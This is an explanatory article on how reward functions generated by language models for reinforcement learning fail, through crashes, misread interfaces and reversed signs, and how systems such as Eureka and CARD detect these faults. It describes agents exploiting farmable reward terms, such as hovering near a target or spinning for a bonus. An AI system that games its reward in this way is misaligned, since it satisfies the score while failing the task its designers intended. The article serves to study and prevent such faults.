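# How reward functions written by language models go wrong, and how the faults are caught

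## How a language model writes a reward function and an agent is trained on it

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a numerical score to what an agent has just done. The agent, which may be a simulated robot hand or a character in a game, learns by practice to behave in whatever way earns the highest total score. Specialists used to write these functions. Since 2023, researchers have handed much of this work to large language models, which take a description of the task and return the function as code, usually in Python. The generated code often works, and on many benchmark tasks it beats what experts wrote by hand. Its failures tend to follow a few recurring patterns. Because an agent trains on a faulty reward as readily as on a sound one, a fault may show only in the agent's behaviour.

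### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot arm, its joint angles and the position of the object it should grasp) and takes an action, such as a set of motor commands. The simulator works out the next state, and the reward function scores the move. The rule that maps what the agent observes to actions is the policy, usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting that network. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and most algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count less:

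G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ...

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives 100 steps later keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 and almost none at γ = 0.9.

Training pushes the policy only towards a higher expected return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy driving task in which safe driving has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Each of the three returns looks reasonable alone, and a designer who checked them one by one could easily miss this ranking.

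### Sparse signals and dense terms

The reward that matches a task exactly is often sparse, giving 1 on success and 0 otherwise. People usually judge the finished policy by a separate measure of this kind, called the task metric (or the fitness function in some papers). It may be a success rate, a distance covered or the number of seconds a pole stays upright.

Sparse rewards are hard to learn from. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 only when it brings its gripper to within 2 cm of a target. An untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random, and if it reaches the target in one episode out of ten thousand, the other 9,999 all return zero. A near miss scores the same as a movement in the wrong direction, so the failed episodes don't show the algorithm how to improve the policy. When an episode does succeed after a hundred actions, the reward doesn't show which of them helped.

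Designers therefore add dense terms, which change a little at every step. The usual form is a weighted sum, R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wn·rn, where each r is a reward term and each w its weight. For the reaching arm, with distances in metres, the code might look like this:

```python
def compute_reward(gripper_pos, target_pos, action):
    d = torch.norm(gripper_pos - target_pos, dim=-1)
    near = torch.exp(-10.0 * d)
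    success = (d < 0.02).float()
    effort = -torch.sum(action ** 2, dim=-1)
    total = 1.0 * near + 10.0 * success + 0.1 * effort
    return total, {"near": near, "success": success, "effort": effort}
```

The first term rises from 0.05 at 30 cm from the target to 0.37 at 10 cm and 0.90 at 1 cm, so any progress increases it. The second is the old sparse signal with a weight of 10. The third discourages violent movement. At 10 cm, with squared motor commands that sum to 0.5, the reward for the step is 0.37 + 0 − 0.05 = 0.32.

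### How people choose the terms

The formula doesn't specify which terms to include or how to weight them, and experts mostly decide both by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the same survey as finding that 89% called their own rewards sub-optimal, and *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) repeats this. The 89% figure deserves less weight than the 92% because no whole number of people out of 24 comes to 89% (21 is 87.5%, 22 is 91.7%), so it must be based on a smaller group or a different count.

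In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), eight research teams explained how they had arrived at their published rewards. All eight had adjusted weights or terms by hand until the agent behaved as they wanted. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still describes this as most practitioners' method.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 participants, mostly doctoral students with training in the field, an hour to design a reward for a small grid world in which an agent must eat as often as possible over 200 steps but can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of the submitted rewards, 53% failed to encode the task, because the best policy under the reward was not the best policy for eating. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. These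 values rank the situations sensibly, but when they are added up over 200 steps, the best policy is to stand at the water and keep drinking. That earns 0.3 a step, up to 60 in all, while every trip to the food risks a string of −1s on the way back. In the interviews, 83% of the participants reasoned in this way, by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

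Booth and colleagues also found that one reward function written by participants led to a cumulative score of 232,055 on the task metric when the learning algorithm was DDQN, and 107 when it was A2C. How well a reward function works depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the code, so even a correct function can produce a useless agent.

These are the standards for judging a language model. The process it replaces was mostly guesswork and produced invalid rewards about half the time on a toy problem.

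### The loop of writing, training, scoring and revising

Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues released in October 2023, automated the trial and error, and most later systems follow its pattern. It starts with a short task description, such as making a four-legged "ant" run forward as fast as possible, and source code from the simulator. A script cuts the code down to the parts that define the state and action variables, leaving out any reward the environment came with. The prompt tells the model, OpenAI's GPT-4, to use only variables that exist in that code.

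GPT-4 then writes a function that returns the total reward and a dictionary of the separate terms, as in the reaching example above. It does this 16 times independently, partly because some of the functions may not run. If half of all attempts crashed, the chance that all 16 would crash is one in 65,536. Ma and colleagues found at least one working function in the first batch in every environment they tried.

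Next, a standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each working reward function, and the task metric scores the policy. For the ant, the metric is progress along the track; for a robot arm opening a cabinet, it is whether the door has opened past a set point. The agent trains on the generated reward, and the metric is used only to compare the finished policies. The goal is to find the reward R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A is the training procedure and F is the task metric.

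Eureka keeps the reward function whose policy scored best and returns its code to GPT-4 with a text summary of how training went, a step called reward reflection. GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions, and the cycle repeats. Each search runs for 5 iterations, and Ma and colleagues ran 5 searches per task, for a total of 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 candidate functions. The revisions can be small or large. In the paper's example, for a hand that turns an object, GPT-4 changed a constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30, changed the form of the distance term, and added a third term for spinning speed.

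GPT-4 wrote better reward functions when it revised them. When Ma and colleagues had it write 32 first drafts with no revision, the best did worse than the result of two rounds of 16. The full procedure outperformed the benchmarks' own reward functions, which the researchers who designed the tasks had written, on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

Other systems judge the trained agent differently. *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) described the environment to the model as a set of Python classes and returned error messages when the code failed to run. It then showed videos of the trained agent to a person, who replied in plain language. Even before that human feedback, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Some newer methods have no access to the task metric and instead use a vision-language model to rate images of the agent.

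A language model can also be given less control over the reward code. In the earlier *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) wrote the reward terms themselves and left the language model to fill in numbers. To make a robot dog stand on two feet, one model completes a prepared template (torso at 0.7 m, pitched up 90 degrees) and a second turns that description into calls to ready-made functions. Each function measures how far some quantity is from its target, and the reward is minus the weighted sum of those gaps. A planner recomputes the best sequence of actions at every control step, so the system trains no policy and a user sees the result at once. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks.

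The model writes so little that it has few chances to write something broken, but it can specify only what the ready-made functions can express. When Ma and colleagues applied the method to two robot hands that had to pour from a kettle into a bucket, the model wrote six instructions to bring one thing close to another, and the hands succeeded 7% of the time. Xie and colleagues found that the method could not handle objects such as chairs, whose shape can't be described by a single point. They tested an adapted version that trained policies, but it used the same kind of templates, and the limit comes from the templates. Free-form code removes that limit but introduces most of the faults described below.

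Three years later, the models are far stronger but the loop is much the same. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh rebuilt 14 methods within one framework, and nearly all of them were variations on writing, training, scoring and revising. The paper includes a real round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, in which the model wrote eight reward functions that all passed the checks for coding errors. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy pressed the button 89% of the time and the worst never did, so passing those checks is a very weak guarantee that a reward function will work. The researchers also found that later rounds bring smaller and smaller gains, probably because most generated rewards are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the weights. If so, a badly conceived term that gets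 through the first selection has a fair chance of still being there at the end, with a different weight.

### Defects and farmable terms

A reward function that runs can still fail for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is a defect, where the code does not compute what its writer meant it to compute. Suppose that in the reaching example the variable `gripper_pos` held the position of the wrist, 10 cm behind the fingertips. An agent that learned to maximize this reward would put its wrist on the target instead of its fingertips. We cannot ask a language model what it meant in the way we could ask a person, but the task description, comments and variable names usually show what the code was meant to compute. A careful reader can find the defect by comparing them with the code line by line, without training an agent.

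A farmable term is a reward term that an agent can collect repeatedly without finishing the task. The code computes what its writer intended, but the writer did not foresee what behaviour would maximise it. The participant who rewarded every step without thirst wrote one. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe another, a correctly computed reward for forward motion. A four-legged robot that is supposed to trot can earn a high reward from this term by pulling itself along with its front legs while its hind legs drag. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour in general to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

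The reaching code also contains a farmable term if episodes end when the gripper reaches the target. Suppose an episode otherwise lasts 100 steps, and the gripper is 3 cm from the target after 20. If it moves to the target, it receives about 10.9 and the episode ends. If it hovers where it is, the `near` term gives it 0.74 on each of the remaining 80 steps, which comes to about 41 at γ = 0.99, minus a small effort penalty. Hovering therefore earns nearly four times as much as reaching the target. If the episode instead continues after success, resting on the target earns 10.9 on every step, and the same function teaches the arm to reach.

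The reward function alone doesn't always show whether an agent can farm a term, because that also depends on the discount factor and the rule for ending an episode. Published work often leaves these out. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined most closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

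## Code that crashes or reads the wrong quantity

Some defects are easy to find because they stop the program. Python parses a whole file before running any of it, so a missing bracket in the reaching function would stop the program before the arm moved. A misspelt variable name causes an error only when Python executes the line. So does a shape mismatch, where the code tries to combine arrays of different sizes, such as the three coordinates of a gripper and the seven angles of an arm's joints. Both errors usually appear on the first step.

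Other errors appear only in certain states of the environment. If the misspelt name is in a branch for when a cube has fallen off the table, the function runs normally until that happens. Code that reads the wrong quantity, like the reaching function whose `gripper_pos` held the position of the wrist, may never raise an error. It returns a number at every step, and training uses that number.

### How often the code fails to run

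Xie and colleagues counted the failures in their own system, Text2Reward. They had GPT-4 write ten reward functions for each of ten tasks in ManiSkill2, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, and checked all 100 by hand. They did this once with a zero-shot prompt, which contained no worked example, and once with a few-shot prompt, which added a verified reward function from a similar task. GPT-4 received no error messages, so the counts are for first drafts.

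| Result | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute taken from the wrong class | 6% | 4% |
| Attribute that does not exist | 3% | 2% |
| Syntax error or shape mismatch | 3% | 3% |
| Function from the wrong package | 1% | 1% |
| Ran without error | 87% | 90% |

The prompt supplies Python classes in which the robot has a gripper pose called `ee_pose` and a cube has a `pose`. Writing `cubeA.ee_pose` would use an attribute from the wrong class, and `cubeA.is_lifted` would use one that doesn't exist. These two kinds of mistake account for 9 of the 13 zero-shot failures and 6 of the 10 few-shot failures, so most of GPT-4's failures came from wrong attribute names rather than invalid Python. The worked example may have helped a little, but with 100 functions in each group, a difference of three failures could easily be chance.

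The paper labels the last row "correct", which it defines as executing without error. A function that ran but measured the wrong thing would therefore count as correct, so 13% and 10% are lower bounds on the share of defective code.

A later test of the same system had far worse results. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, ran Text2Reward zero-shot with a newer version of GPT-4, generating 16 functions for each of 12 tasks, and 48% failed. The rate ranged from 25% for opening a cabinet door to 88% for unlocking a door. The average on the ManiSkill2 tasks alone was 47%, so the other half of the tasks, which came from a different benchmark, don't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues attribute the failures to undefined variables and to code that did not follow the required template. The earlier audit has no category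 for broken templates, so the two groups may have counted different things, and they also used different models. A crash rate depends on the model, the prompt and the definition of failure, so it is risky to apply it to another system.

In the same comparison the template method of Yu and colleagues, which leaves the model little to write, failed only 6% of the time.

### Misread action numbers and missing fields

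*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on misread interfaces. Its experiments mainly use MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds in which an agent may have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step the reward function receives the agent's action as a whole number from 0 to 6, along with a dictionary called `info` that holds facts such as the agent's position and what it is carrying.

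In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. The numbers don't indicate these meanings, and with a short prompt Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, sometimes mapped them to the wrong actions. Wang and colleagues later added a reminder to the prompt that the numbers are not compass directions. If a model misreads action 0 as "move up" and writes a function that gives a small bonus for it, the code runs without errors, and the agent can collect the bonus by spinning on the spot.

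Haiku also used fields that the `info` dictionary did not document. Whether that causes a crash depends on how the code looks the field up. If there is no field called `door_open`, these two lines behave quite differently:

```python
bonus = 0.3 if info["door_open"] else 0.0              # stops with a KeyError
bonus = 0.3 if info.get("door_open", False) else 0.0   # always 0.0
```

The second line supplies a default value for a missing entry, a common defensive programming practice. Here the default prevents a crash, but the bonus is never awarded. The generated code that Wang and colleagues print uses the same pattern for a field that does exist, a text description of the latest event, and then searches the text for "opened door". If the text had been "door opened" instead, that bonus would also never have been awarded, and the code would not have crashed.

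Misreadings like this were one of two recurring failures under the short prompt, though the audit was qualitative and didn't measure how often they occurred. Wang and colleagues then wrote a complete description of the interface, with the meaning of all seven actions, the codes for every object and colour, and the name and type of every guaranteed field. They gave it to Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's much stronger Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. None of the accepted functions used an undocumented field or an invalid action number.

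That result is good evidence that many misreadings come from the prompt and that better documentation removes them, but it has two weaknesses. An automatic check for invalid action numbers can find a 7 or a 9, but it would pass a function that wrongly treats 0 as "up", because 0 is a valid number. The accepted functions had also passed a validator, so they were clean partly because faulty ones had been rejected.

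The rejected attempts help with the second problem. Haiku had 80 functions accepted and Opus had 76, and neither had any rejected. DeepSeek had 80 accepted and 29 rejected, a rejection rate of 27%. All 29 rejections occurred while it was revising an earlier function. In 14 cases the program could not extract a function from the model's reply. Another 11 functions tried to import a module, which the prompt had forbidden, 3 returned something other than the required pair of a number and a dictionary, and 1 used `np`, the usual short name for the NumPy library, without defining it. No function was rejected for misreading an action or field. Many of these functions might have run without error in a more permissive setting.

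Haiku was less reliable on other tasks. Wang and colleagues had it write rewards for two simulated robots that run or hop, and picked the best of three. Because of validation failures, only 5 of 10 runs on one robot and 4 of 10 on the other produced usable results.

### Execution feedback

The usual remedy for a crash is to run the code before training and return any error message to the model. This is execution feedback, and it takes five steps:

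1. A program extracts the function from the model's reply.
2. It loads the function in a sandbox, a restricted setting that withholds most of Python's built-in functions. Wang and colleagues allow basic operations such as `abs`, `min`, `max` and `len`, so generated code cannot open files, for instance.
3. It calls the function with dummy inputs, which are made-up values of the right type and shape. For MiniGrid these could be a 7 × 7 × 3 array of zeros, the action 2 and an `info` dictionary with every field filled in.
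4. If Python raises an error, the program records the traceback, a report that gives the type of error and the line where it occurred.
5. The model receives the error, writes a corrected version, and the test starts again. Wang and colleagues allow up to three retries.

Returning the error message to the model works well because the message is specific. A traceback reporting that a rigid object has no attribute `ee_pose` identifies the line, the object and the mistaken name, which leaves little to diagnose. Xie and colleagues found that the error rate in Text2Reward fell from 10% to nearly zero with this step.

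Calling the models is also cheap. Wang and colleagues logged 466 calls at an estimated total cost of $9.49, or about two cents each. Xie and colleagues took between half an hour and ten hours to train one policy, depending on the task.

### Repairing, regenerating and oversampling

A repair may also change what the function rewards. Suppose a function fails because the term for the distance between the fingertips and the object combines two arrays of different shapes. The model could fix the shapes or delete the term. Both versions pass the test, but the second no longer rewards the hand for approaching the object.

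Sun and colleagues raise this risk as a possibility, not a measured effect. Their system, CARD, therefore discards any function that fails the test and asks for a new one, up to ten times. The prompt also forbids the model to invent variables or attributes. With this method, an average of 12% of the generated functions failed across tasks, compared with 17% for Eureka.

That difference is too small to mean much. CARD needs only three working functions per task, a first draft and two revisions. Its failure rates were zero on eight tasks and 25%, 25%, 40% and 57% on the other four, which is consistent with 8 failures in about 44 attempts, or 18% overall. CARD has a clearer advantage in token use. It used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) per task, while Eureka used about 663,000. Eureka's extra tokens protect it from crashes and also let it select the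 best of the functions that run.

Eureka instead relies on at least one function in each batch of 16 running without a crash. If each function crashes with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that all 16 crash is p¹⁶. At the 13% rate from the Text2Reward audit, that is less than one in a hundred trillion.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that samples fail independently. The model draws each sample separately, but all 16 share a prompt, and if the prompt misnames a variable that every sensible reward needs, all 16 may crash. Suppose all 16 crash on one task in ten, and only 3.3% of functions fail on the other nine. The average failure rate is still 13%, but the chance of losing a whole batch on a randomly chosen task is now 10%.

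Real failure rates vary this much between tasks. In the test by Sun and colleagues, 14 of 16 Text2Reward functions failed on the door-unlocking task. At that rate, all 16 functions in a batch would fail 12% of the time, and ten successive attempts would all fail 26% of the time. In such a case a traceback is more useful than another sample, because it shows the model which name is wrong. Eureka also makes wrong names less likely by including the simulator's code in the prompt.

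### Errors that wait for a rare state

A test on dummy inputs executes only the lines that those inputs reach. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write rewards for agents that search for diamonds, trees and animals in Minecraft, a game in which players explore and mine a world made of blocks. One input to the reward function is a dictionary of the block types in view, with the distance and direction of the nearest block of each type. Types out of view are missing from the dictionary, so an expression such as `current_nearest_blocks["lava"]` works when lava is visible and crashes when it is not. A test dictionary that includes lava would not expose the fault.

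Two other inputs can cause similar errors. The list of the agent's past positions grows by one entry per step, so a function that looks ten steps back fails at the start of an episode. The dictionary the function can use to store information between steps starts empty, so code that reads an entry before writing it also fails. Li and colleagues include both index errors and uninitialised dictionary keys in their list of runtime errors.

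Errors of that kind appear early, but a misspelt name in a branch that runs only when a diamond is in sight can stay hidden for much longer. If that branch runs once in 50,000 steps on average, a 100-step test would have a 0.2% chance of triggering the error. Over the 256,000 frames on which Li and colleagues trained their agents, the chance would be about 99%.

Li and colleagues continue to collect execution feedback while the agent plays. When the reward function raises an error, the traceback goes to GPT-4, which revises the code. This covers every state the agent visits, including those nobody thought to test, but the crash may come well into a training run.

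### Code that runs and measures the wrong thing

Code that reads the wrong quantity can run without producing a traceback, however long the agent plays. Li and colleagues give the example of a penalty meant to keep the agent away from lava, in which the model writes "magma" where the game uses "lava". Checking whether "magma" is in the dictionary is valid Python but always returns false, so the agent never receives the penalty. The system has a second language model review the code, partly to find such mistakes.

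Published reward functions contain subtler cases. The example that Ma and colleagues print for a hand turning an object to a target orientation has one in its rotation term. Simulators commonly store an orientation as four numbers, called a quaternion, and reversing the sign of all four gives the same orientation. GPT-4's code multiplies the object's four numbers by the target's and adds up the products. The sum is 1 if the orientations match, but −1 if they match with opposite signs. The code then computes

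difference = |sum − 1| / 2, rotation reward = exp(−20 × difference)

When the sum is 1, the difference is 0 and the reward is 1. When the sum is −1, the difference is 1, its largest possible value, and the reward is about 0.000000002. An object a quarter-turn from the target, with matching signs, gets a reward of 0.05. So whenever the simulator gives the two orientations opposite signs, a perfect result gets a far smaller reward than a poor one. Taking the absolute value of the sum first would fix this. GPT-4's revision adjusted the constant and kept the faulty line.

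Whether reward code is correct can depend on the simulator's details. CARD's reward for unlocking a door includes a bonus proportional to 1 − |openness| when the gripper is close to its target. Sun and colleagues describe this bonus as encouraging the gripper to close, but their prompt gives openness a range from −1 to 1. On that scale, the bonus is highest at 0, where the gripper is half open, and falls to zero when it is fully closed. If the simulator instead supplies values from 0 to 1, the same line rewards closing.

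Reading the wrong quantity does not always ruin training. For a one-legged robot that had to do a back flip, GPT-4 wrote a term with a comment that it penalises touching the ground with anything other than the foot. The code never checks for contact, and instead subtracts 100 whenever the top of the robot is below a height of 1.25 or either of two joint angles is negative. The reward for flipping also measures the wrong thing, how fast the foot joint turns rather than how fast the body does. Xie and colleagues nevertheless judged all 100 recorded attempts to be successful back flips. Back flips evidently still earned reward under these badly chosen terms, but nobody could have known that from the code running without error.

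A clean run shows that a reward function returns a number for the inputs it received, but not that the number is right. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, all of Haiku's first drafts written with the complete interface description passed the syntax and interface checks. Agents trained on them succeeded 52% of the time on average on KeyCorridor, a MiniGrid task in which the agent must find a key and get through a locked door. The standard deviation across ten runs was 44 percentage points, which suggests that most agents learned the task either almost completely or hardly at all. Luck in training may account for some of that spread, but the checks would not have separated any better functions from worse ones.

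## Terms that push the agent in the wrong direction

A reward term can measure the right quantity but change the reward in the wrong direction. For example, the reward should rise as the gripper nears its target and fall as the robot wastes energy. If the code reverses a term's direction, the learning algorithm works as well as before but trains the agent to do what the designer wanted it to avoid.

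A term with the wrong sign does more damage than a missing one. Suppose an underwater vehicle should lose 5 points for each collision. If the model leaves out the term, the reward is 5 points too high after a collision. If it writes a plus for a minus, the vehicle gains 5 points and the reward is 10 too high. *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for finding errors in optimisation programs written by language models, describes the same fault in a warehouse program that should minimise costs. A minus sign in front of the cost of running out of stock makes shortages lower the total. According to the paper, such errors are often harder to detect than omissions because the term is there when a reviewer looks for it.

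### How the direction gets reversed

The simplest mistake is to add a distance instead of subtracting it. For the reaching arm, `total = d + 10.0 * success` includes both the distance and the success bonus, but it rewards the arm for staying away from the target. An arm that holds its gripper 80 cm from the target receives 0.8 per step, or about 51 over a 100-step episode at γ = 0.99. If the episode ends on success, an arm that goes straight to the target receives little more than 10.

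A double negative has the same effect. The reaching code defined effort as a negative number and added it. A model that remembers only that effort is a penalty might subtract it:

```python
effort = -torch.sum(action ** 2, dim=-1)              # already negative
total = 1.0 * near + 10.0 * success - 0.1 * effort    # so this is a bonus
```

With seven motors at full power, the squared commands sum to 7 and the last term adds 0.7 a step. That is nearly twice the 0.37 that the arm receives for being 10 cm from the target. Misleading variable names make this sign error easier to make. Ma and colleagues reprint a human-written reward for two hands pouring from a kettle, in which a variable called `right_hand_dist_rew` holds a plain distance. The final line correctly subtracts it, but a programmer who trusted the name would add it.

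Taking an absolute value can discard the direction of movement. Rewarding |v| instead of the forward velocity v gives a robot the same reward for running backwards as for running forwards. In a less obvious case, Ma and colleagues had a person comment on a simulated humanoid that was learning to run. The first policy moved in squat jumps, so GPT-4 added a reward for "alternating leg movements", which it computed as the absolute difference between two joint positions. Alternation is a change over time, but this term depends only on the positions at a single instant, so it gives just as much reward if the same leg stays in front for the whole episode. The next policy did alternate its legs, in a low duck walk, but the one after that hopped on one foot. The term may have encouraged the hopping, although the function had too many other terms to be sure.

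The term may not even have measured the legs. The simulator code shows that it used the first two joints in the robot's list. The same paper prints the full list for another simulator's version of the humanoid, in which the first two joints bend the waist.

Exponentials cause a different kind of reversal. exp(−10·d) shrinks as the distance d grows, so it works well as a reward for being close. But if a model subtracts a function of this shape as a penalty on speed, the penalty shrinks as the agent speeds up. Eureka's prompt suggests exponentials for keeping rewards within a fixed range, which probably helps explain why GPT-4 used them so often.

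### Three direction errors in Eureka's printed example

Ma and colleagues illustrate Eureka's revisions with a reward function for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation. Based on the published code, the function seems to contain three direction errors. The paper does not report these errors and prints the function to show how flexibly GPT-4 edits. The figure shows old and new lines together, so identifying the first version requires some inference.

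In the first version, the code finds the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip, stores it as `distance_reward`, and appears to add it to the total reward. The term is worth 0.02 if the nearest fingertip is 2 cm away and 0.30 if it is 30 cm away, so the hand gets more reward for moving all its fingers away from the object it is supposed to turn. The revision replaces the distance with exp(−10 × distance) and gives it a weight of 0.3. The term now rewards closeness, with a value of 0.25 at 2 cm and 0.01 at 30 cm. The figure labels this edit as a change of functional form and doesn't show whether GPT-4 had noticed that the original term rewarded distance.

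The same revision adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5. Above that, it lowers the total reward by 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which shrinks as speed increases. The table compares this penalty with one that grows with speed, 0.2 × (1 − exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))).

| Speed | Cost as printed | Cost with a growing penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
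| 0.51 | 0.190 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.121 | 0.079 |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.184 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.199 |

The printed penalty is highest just above the threshold and almost disappears at three times the threshold. A hand that turns the object at 0.6 can escape the penalty by slowing to 0.5 or by speeding up. If it slows down gradually, the penalty first rises from 0.121 to nearly 0.2, while any increase in speed lowers it immediately. Learning algorithms make small adjustments, so the term mostly pushes a hand that is already over the limit to turn the object faster.

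The remaining error is in how the rotation term handles reversed signs, which can also make the agent turn the object the wrong way. Suppose the object is already at the target, but the simulator stores the four numbers for its orientation with the opposite signs and updates them smoothly as the object turns. The reward starts near zero and rises continuously, reaching 0.00005 after half a turn, 0.05 after three quarters of a turn and 1 after a full turn. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for turning the object away from the correct position and through a full circle. In the first half-turn, though, the reward increases so little that an agent would have almost nothing to learn from.

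A human-written reward in the same paper avoids this problem because it computes the angle between two orientations from the length of part of the quaternion, and that length is the same for both signs.

### Wrong directions in functions that scored well

The printed example may be simplified for illustration, but the paper's appendix includes an output, described there as unmodified, with the same kind of speed penalty. The threshold is 5, the constant 10 and the weight 1, so the penalty falls from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to 0.00005 at a speed of 6. GPT-4's explanation calls it a penalty for large angular velocities.

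The policy trained with this penalty scored 10.43 on the task metric, which counts consecutive successes, compared with 9.29 for the version without it. Ma and colleagues trained only one policy on each intermediate function, so the difference could be luck, or faster turning might produce more successes. Either way, the score did not reveal the fault, because the metric measures whether the object reaches its targets, not how fast it spins. A reversed main term would probably lower the score so much that Eureka would discard the function when selecting the best candidate, but a reversed minor term can survive, particularly if it concerns safety or smoothness and the metric measures neither.

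GPT-4 did not always make this mistake. For a running humanoid, it wrote an energy term of −exp(effort / 5), which goes from −1 at rest to −2.2 at an effort of 4, so the penalty grows with effort. When it revised the kettle reward, it subtracted 1 − exp(−0.1 × distance), which also grows with distance, as it should, and success rose from 11% to 91% with the revised function. The speed penalty would have worked if GPT-4 had included the same "1 −" in it.

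One of Eureka's highest-scoring functions contains several terms that push the agent in the wrong direction. On the object-turning task, it improved on the sparse reward by 1.45 times as much as the human-written reward did, and its values correlated negatively with the human reward (−0.26). Ma and colleagues cite such functions as evidence that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

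The code suggests a less favorable explanation, which is that the reward can increase when the fingertips move away from the object. The fingertip score is exp(−10 × distance) within 10 cm of the object, and 1 beyond that. A fingertip 9 cm away scores 0.41, and moving it past 10 cm raises its score to 1. A separate penalty of 0.5 applies if any fingertip is more than 10 cm away, but it does not always cancel the gain. With the orientation score at 1, the reward is 0.41 when all the fingertips are at 9 cm and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when all of them are beyond 10 cm.

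The orientation score also misleads the agent, because it treats a measure of similarity as a distance. It gives 1 for a perfect match, 0.78 for an error of 120 degrees and 1 again for an error of 180 degrees. Its highest value, 1.65, goes to the correct orientation stored with opposite signs. The agent may have done well because that peak is a correct answer, so good performance is poor evidence that each term in a reward function rewards the right behavior.

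### Reversed instructions in the prompt

The error can also come from the task description rather than the language model. Ma and colleagues took most of their task descriptions from the benchmarks. The description of the DoorOpenInward task says that an open door must be closed, but the task metric counts a success when a door-handle distance is greater than 0.5. If that is the distance between the handles of a double door, as the name suggests, the metric rewards opening. A model that followed the description would then write a reward for the opposite of the task. Eureka has some protection because it selects functions by the metric, but a system that writes one function and trains on it would have none.

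Ma and colleagues' adaptation of the prompt for Yu and colleagues' template method contains a similar slip. One function in the prompt rewards a large distance between two objects but is described as making them "get closer to each other". The description looks like a copy of the one for the opposite function. In the kettle example, the model used only the function that brings objects together, so the slip did no harm there.

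### The reversed collision penalty

In *Large Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024; not the group that made Text2Reward) tested directly whether a language model could find a wrong sign. Their system, ERFSL, writes rewards for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors. The vehicles must avoid collisions, stay inside a boundary, reach sensors before their stored data overflows, and save energy.

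ERFSL has OpenAI's GPT-4o write one reward term for each requirement and tests the terms separately. After a training run, a language model reads the log and judges whether the term achieved its requirement. If it judges that the term failed, the term goes to a reward critic, a language model instructed to list possible reasons for the failure, check the simulator's code and the requirement, and then write a corrected term. A separate stage sets the terms' weights.

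In one test, the researchers changed `reward -=` to `reward +=` in the collision term, so that vehicles were rewarded for colliding. The critic found and corrected the error. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the whole reward function and its training results, in a prompt modelled on Eureka's. GPT-4o changed only the weights, even when they added "This code contains errors." to the prompt.

The critic probably did better because its problem was much smaller. It was given a single term and a requirement of zero collisions, and told that the term had failed, so it only had to compare one line of code with one sentence. The model it was compared with had a hint that the code contained errors, but still had to work out which of several terms was faulty and whether the fault was in its form or its weight.

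The experiment is too small to show how reliable either method is. It used one custom task with one deliberately added fault, and Xie, Xu and colleagues show example outputs without reporting the number of attempts. The comparison also changed several things at once, since the critic had step-by-step instructions as well as a narrower question. The experiment did not test Eureka itself, which writes 16 revisions at a time and, in an example printed in its paper, replaced a distance term that seems to have pushed the agent the wrong way.

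Its critic also dealt with faults that GPT-4o had made unprompted in its first drafts, including miscalculated distances to the boundary and "symbolic errors". The latter are probably wrong signs, because the paper also calls plus and minus signs symbols. One round of feedback was enough to correct each term, both with GPT-4o and with the smaller GPT-4o mini. The paper doesn't report how many of the faults were sign errors.

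### Why a new weight cannot repair a sign

Changing the weights was a useless response to the reversed penalty. Write an episode's return as

G = w·C + O

where C is the number of collisions, w is the weight of the reversed term, and O is everything else. Take two policies with the same O. For every positive w, the one with more collisions has the higher return. Multiplying w by 10 or dividing it by 10 changes how much a collision earns, but a collision still earns something.

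The weight w, the number of points the agent earns per collision, affects how much other reward it will give up to collide. Suppose ramming other vehicles adds 10 collisions to an episode but loses the agent 20 points of data collection. At w = 5, ramming gains 50 − 20 = 30 points, so the agent rams. At w = 1, ramming loses 10 points, so the agent stops, although it still prefers any collision that loses it less than one point of other reward.

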